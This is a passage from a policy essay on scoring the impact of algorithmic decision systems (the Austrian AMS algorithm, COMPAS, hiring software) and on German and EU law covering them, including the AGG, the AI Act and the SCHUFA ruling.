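| | Cautious | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (A1) | 2: a state body runs it | 2: the same |
| Dependency (A2) | 1: people can also look for work on their own | 2: publicly funded training has no real substitute |
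| Self-determination (SE1) | 0: caseworkers take the final decision | 2: caseworkers will mostly follow the computer |
| Adaptation (SE2) | 1: an official forecast has authority | 1: the same, and nobody can adapt their age or sex |
| Reach (C1) | 1: still a trial | 2: meant for the whole country |
| System change (C2) | 0: the AMS always had to choose whom to support | 2: support goes where it has most effect instead of where people need it most |
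| Discrimination (C3) | 1: marks women down, but the effect on support is unclear | 2: marks women down and may make their chances worse |
| **Impact score** | **6** | **13** |

The cautious total is lower than the published score for platform work, and the severe total is higher than the published score for predictive policing. The two totals differ by 7 points, 4 of which come from self-determination and system change. Evidence could narrow the gap on both criteria. Records of how often caseworkers changed the computer's grouping would help with self-determination, and figures for spending on the bottom group before and after the grouping was introduced would help with system change. In October 2020 Kolleck and Orwat wrote that an evaluation was still to come. Both scorers would probably recommend a closer look, because even the cautious total is more than twice the 2.5 points for telematics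 insurance, which Vieth and Wagner think one could reasonably leave out of a deeper investigation.

The AMS case also shows the problem with scoring unknowns as 0. Kolleck and Orwat think the public would probably never have learned how the algorithm rated women with caring duties if the developers had kept the formula secret. A less open agency using the same formula could have received a lower discrimination score.

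Self-determination is also central to the legal dispute. In *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?*, Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2019) point out that discrimination law applies to the decision about support and not to the computer's rating, even if the decision rests mainly on that rating. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it hardly helps when a caseworker formally makes the decision. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann fear that caseworkers will simply adopt the computer's recommendation and that a woman will then have to prove that she differs from the statistics.

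Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back, asking how much the computed chances determine what caseworkers do in practice.

The two AMS scores show how far apart two defensible readings can be, but they don't measure how much real scorers would disagree. Vieth and Wagner propose group scoring but report no trial of it. A useful trial would give every scorer the same file on each system and publish the spread of scores for each criterion as well as for the total.

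## What should follow from a high score, and what Germany has done

Vieth and Wagner want stricter standards for systems with greater potential impact on participation. They ask operators to state their systems' goals explicitly, call for the protection of diversity, fair competition and the rule of law, and want a public debate about where such systems should be used. They name few concrete measures. If a retailer's hiring software scored 10, the retailer would learn that someone should examine it, but not who would do so, what powers they would have, or what the retailer might have to change.

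### The safeguards proposed in 2018

In 2018 the Bertelsmann Stiftung published a catalogue of measures, *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, by Krüger and Lischka. They collected proposals from the international debate, many of them still only ideas, and noted who could put each one into practice and how far it had been developed.

The first measure is to tell people that a system is being used, because nobody can object to software they don't know about. EU data protection law already required operators to explain the logic and likely effects of fully automated decisions. Krüger and Lischka wanted similar rules for software that only recommends decisions, since staff seldom depart from its recommendations.

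One way to explain a decision is to tell people the smallest change that would have altered the result. A bank could tell a rejected borrower what income would have been enough. Krüger and Lischka like the idea but warn that it can leave bad data and unrepresentative samples undetected. In hiring, a woman might correctly be told that she needed two more years of experience and still not know whether the software rejects women more often than men.

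They also propose that operators write a statement of the expected effects before using a system, as builders do in an environmental impact assessment. It would cover the system's goals, the quality of its data and the expected results. For software that assigns hospital beds, it could show whether the aim was to fill beds, bill insurers or give patients the best care. Krüger and Lischka want the people affected to have a say in such choices, for example through review boards.

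Their other proposals include formal ways to object, public oversight and legal guarantees that outsiders can audit a system. They also want a variety of systems in use, because an error does more damage when one program dominates a field. The state could encourage this through its purchasing, by making training data accessible and by supporting development in the public interest.

### Why auditors need access

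Researchers can learn something about a system without the operator's help, but doing so takes a lot of work. Before the 2017 federal election, AlgorithmWatch asked volunteers to install a browser extension that passed on their Google results for 16 politicians and parties. Up to 600 people a day took part. The project found little personalisation, but the volunteers were not a representative sample. Krüger and Lischka conclude that operators in some fields should have to give researchers standardised access. Where secrecy is justified, they suggest a closed group of experts bound to confidentiality.

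Access is of little use if the auditor accepts the wrong measure of quality. Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, tested the maker's figure of 70 percent for COMPAS, the US program that predicts reoffending. The figure means that if you pick one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the program scores the reoffender higher 70 percent of the time. But a judge assesses one defendant at a time. For serious offences the figure was also 70 percent, yet only 20 percent of the people classed as high-risk went on to commit one.

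In their example, 10 of 100 people reoffend, and the program ranks them 4th, 5th, 19th, 20th, 21st, 35th, 36th, 59th, 60th and 66th for risk. This puts 630 of the 900 possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender in the right order, or 70 percent, but only two of the ten people ranked highest reoffend.

Krafft and Zweig needed only published data, not the program's code, to find this. They still consider such outside tests insufficient for systems used by the state, and want quality checks throughout development and use. They also point out that publishing an algorithm can help people manipulate its results, as website owners learned to do with Google's search after its founders published the PageRank algorithm in 1998.

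### What later authors took from the paper

Krüger and Lischka cite Vieth and Wagner for the principle that the more a system could affect participation, the more closely it should be examined. They repeat several of the paper's questions, including how powerful the operator is and how many people the system reaches, but don't assign points. Vieth and Wagner's impact score is meant for choosing which systems auditors should examine first, but Krüger and Lischka suggest a new classification for this, based on complexity, field of use, operator and risk.

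This is clear influence, but it doesn't show independent interest in Vieth and Wagner's paper, because Lischka had also been responsible for the paper's content at the foundation. Other citations are minor. Kolleck and Orwat list the paper in their bibliography. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?*, cite it for the expectation that staff will decide more efficiently with software, which is unrelated to the score.

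### Four ways to grade the same hiring software

Later German and EU schemes attach duties to their grades. To compare them, imagine a program that several large retailers use to reject the lowest-ranked 30 percent of applicants before anyone reads their applications. It learned its rules from past hiring decisions, and its maker keeps those rules secret.

On Vieth and Wagner's scale, it could reasonably get 2 points each for self-determination and discrimination and 1 for each of the other five criteria, for a total of 9.

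Krafft and Zweig's 2019 risk matrix places a system in one of five classes, from 0 to 4, based on the harm it could do and how easily people can contest its results or switch to an alternative. The hiring program would probably be in class 2, or in class 3 if it screened applicants for most employers in the industry.

The federal government's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels in 2019, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Kolleck and Orwat object that the commission didn't define harm, which makes the levels hard to separate. Level 3 seems fair for the hiring program, but someone who considers losing a job opportunity a serious harm could choose level 4.

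The EU's AI Act of 2024 identifies high-risk systems mainly through a list of uses, which includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It makes exceptions for minor tasks, but not for systems that profile people, as this one does.

| Scheme | Grade for the hiring program | What the grade would require |
|---|---|---|
| Vieth and Wagner's impact score | 9 out of 14 | Nothing; it is a reason for a closer look |
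| Krafft and Zweig's risk matrix | Class 2, possibly 3 | Class 2: outside testing and checks of the input data. Class 3: also a decision process that people can follow |
| Data Ethics Commission | Level 3, possibly 4 | Level 3: disclosure, a risk assessment and possibly approval before use. Level 4: also possible continuous monitoring through a live interface |
| AI Act | High-risk | Maker: risk management, checks for bias, documentation and a conformity assessment. Employer: human oversight and informing applicants |

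Only the AI Act is law, and it is less demanding than it may appear from the table, because the maker of hiring software can normally carry out the conformity assessment itself. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system, but an ordinary private retailer does not have to.

Unlike the impact score, the Act also leaves out simple programs that only carry out rules written by people, since it covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The Polish job-centre software is one of these simple programs, so it might fall outside the Act, though it easily passes Vieth and Wagner's two filters.

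The Act's requirement for human oversight depends on what employers allow their staff to do. Adensamer and colleagues argue that an employee's responsibility must never exceed their practical power to decide. A recruiter who can't overrule the software, or hasn't learned how it works, shouldn't take the blame for its discrimination. They developed a digital tool, VerA, with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to help organisations assign these responsibilities before introducing a system.

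### Does the AGG reach algorithms?

In principle, Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) applies whether a manager or a computer makes the decision. It prohibits using a protected trait directly to someone's disadvantage, subject to exceptions, and also covers apparently neutral criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Kolleck and Orwat cite the legal scholar Gabriele Britz's criticism that these exceptions are too vague to settle how much unfairness to individuals is acceptable for the sake of efficiency.

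The AGG offers weaker protection when a disadvantage isn't linked to a protected trait. Kolleck and Orwat describe a teacher in Hanover who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of the district he lived in, although his own credit rating was apparently above average. To rely on the act, he would have had to connect the refusal to a protected trait such as ethnic origin. The Data Ethics Commission and the legal scholar Mario Martini have both suggested considering wider protection.

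### Who has to prove it, and who can sue

Section 22 of the AGG shifts the burden of proof to the employer only after the applicant has produced evidence. According to Kolleck and Orwat, applicants must show that they were treated differently and that they differ in a protected trait. They must also present indications that the trait was more likely than not the cause, which someone with a single rejection letter can hardly do.

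Martini proposes that using a black box, a system whose workings can't be inspected, should itself count as sufficient indication of discrimination. The employer would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. This would burden employers whose opaque software is fair, but employers can at least obtain the software's results for different groups, which applicants cannot. Kolleck and Orwat suggest having anti-discrimination bodies investigate and take legal action on behalf of the people affected.

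A right for associations to sue would address the same problem. Few people will go to court on their own over one low-wage job. Consumer associations can already sue over some data protection violations, and Martini wants to extend this to algorithmic decisions. The AGG lets anti-discrimination associations assist claimants in court. Works councils and trade unions represented in a company can also sue an employer for gross violations, but they can't claim compensation for a rejected applicant.

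Two studies for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency support reform. Orwat's 2020 study is a main source for his report with Kolleck, so it is unsurprising that the two agree. The other is a 2023 legal opinion, *Automatisch benachteiligt*, in which Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh call for changing the AGG to cover automated decisions more clearly and make them easier to challenge.

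There is also a reasonable case for relying on existing law. The AGG already applies regardless of the technology used, and data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. Martini wants these assessments to cover discrimination, but Kolleck and Orwat note that German data protection authorities' guidance already includes it. The industry association Bitkom argues that the AI Act's rules overburden companies and has pressed for simpler duties that take effect later. Companies have good reason to object to duplicate paperwork, but the existing impact assessments don't solve the problem of proof, because a company doesn't have to publish its assessment and a rejected applicant may never see it.

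### The SCHUFA ruling

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union restricted companies' ability to argue that the EU's limits on fully automated decisions didn't apply to them because their software only produced a score and a person made the decision. Companies had been able to argue this for years. The case was about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score.

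The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Such a decision is allowed only with safeguards and under certain exceptions, for example if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented.

The ruling partly meets what Krüger and Lischka asked for in 2018, since software that formally only advises can now fall under the stricter rules. It would probably also apply to a hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow. It helps applicants less when a recruiter really does weigh the score against other information, and they will struggle to tell which is happening. The ruling also doesn't address equal treatment, and discrimination can occur both in lawful automated decisions and in those made entirely by people.

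In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract. Companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data, in a form the person can understand. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

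### The position in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on a new date of 2 December 2027. Some of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including one on most software that infers people's emotions at work.

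Member states were supposed to designate their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but the German cabinet did not approve its bill until February 2026. The bill gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks.

Works councils, which represent employees, have a say in a German company's guidelines for selecting staff. Since 2021, the law has stated that this also applies when the company uses AI to draw up the guidelines.

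Reform of the AGG has been slower. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to revise the act but collapsed in November 2024 without doing so. Two EU directives adopted that year add pressure by requiring member states to strengthen their equality bodies, including their role in court, by June 2026. But a country can comply by letting its equality body support individual claimants, without letting associations sue in their own name.
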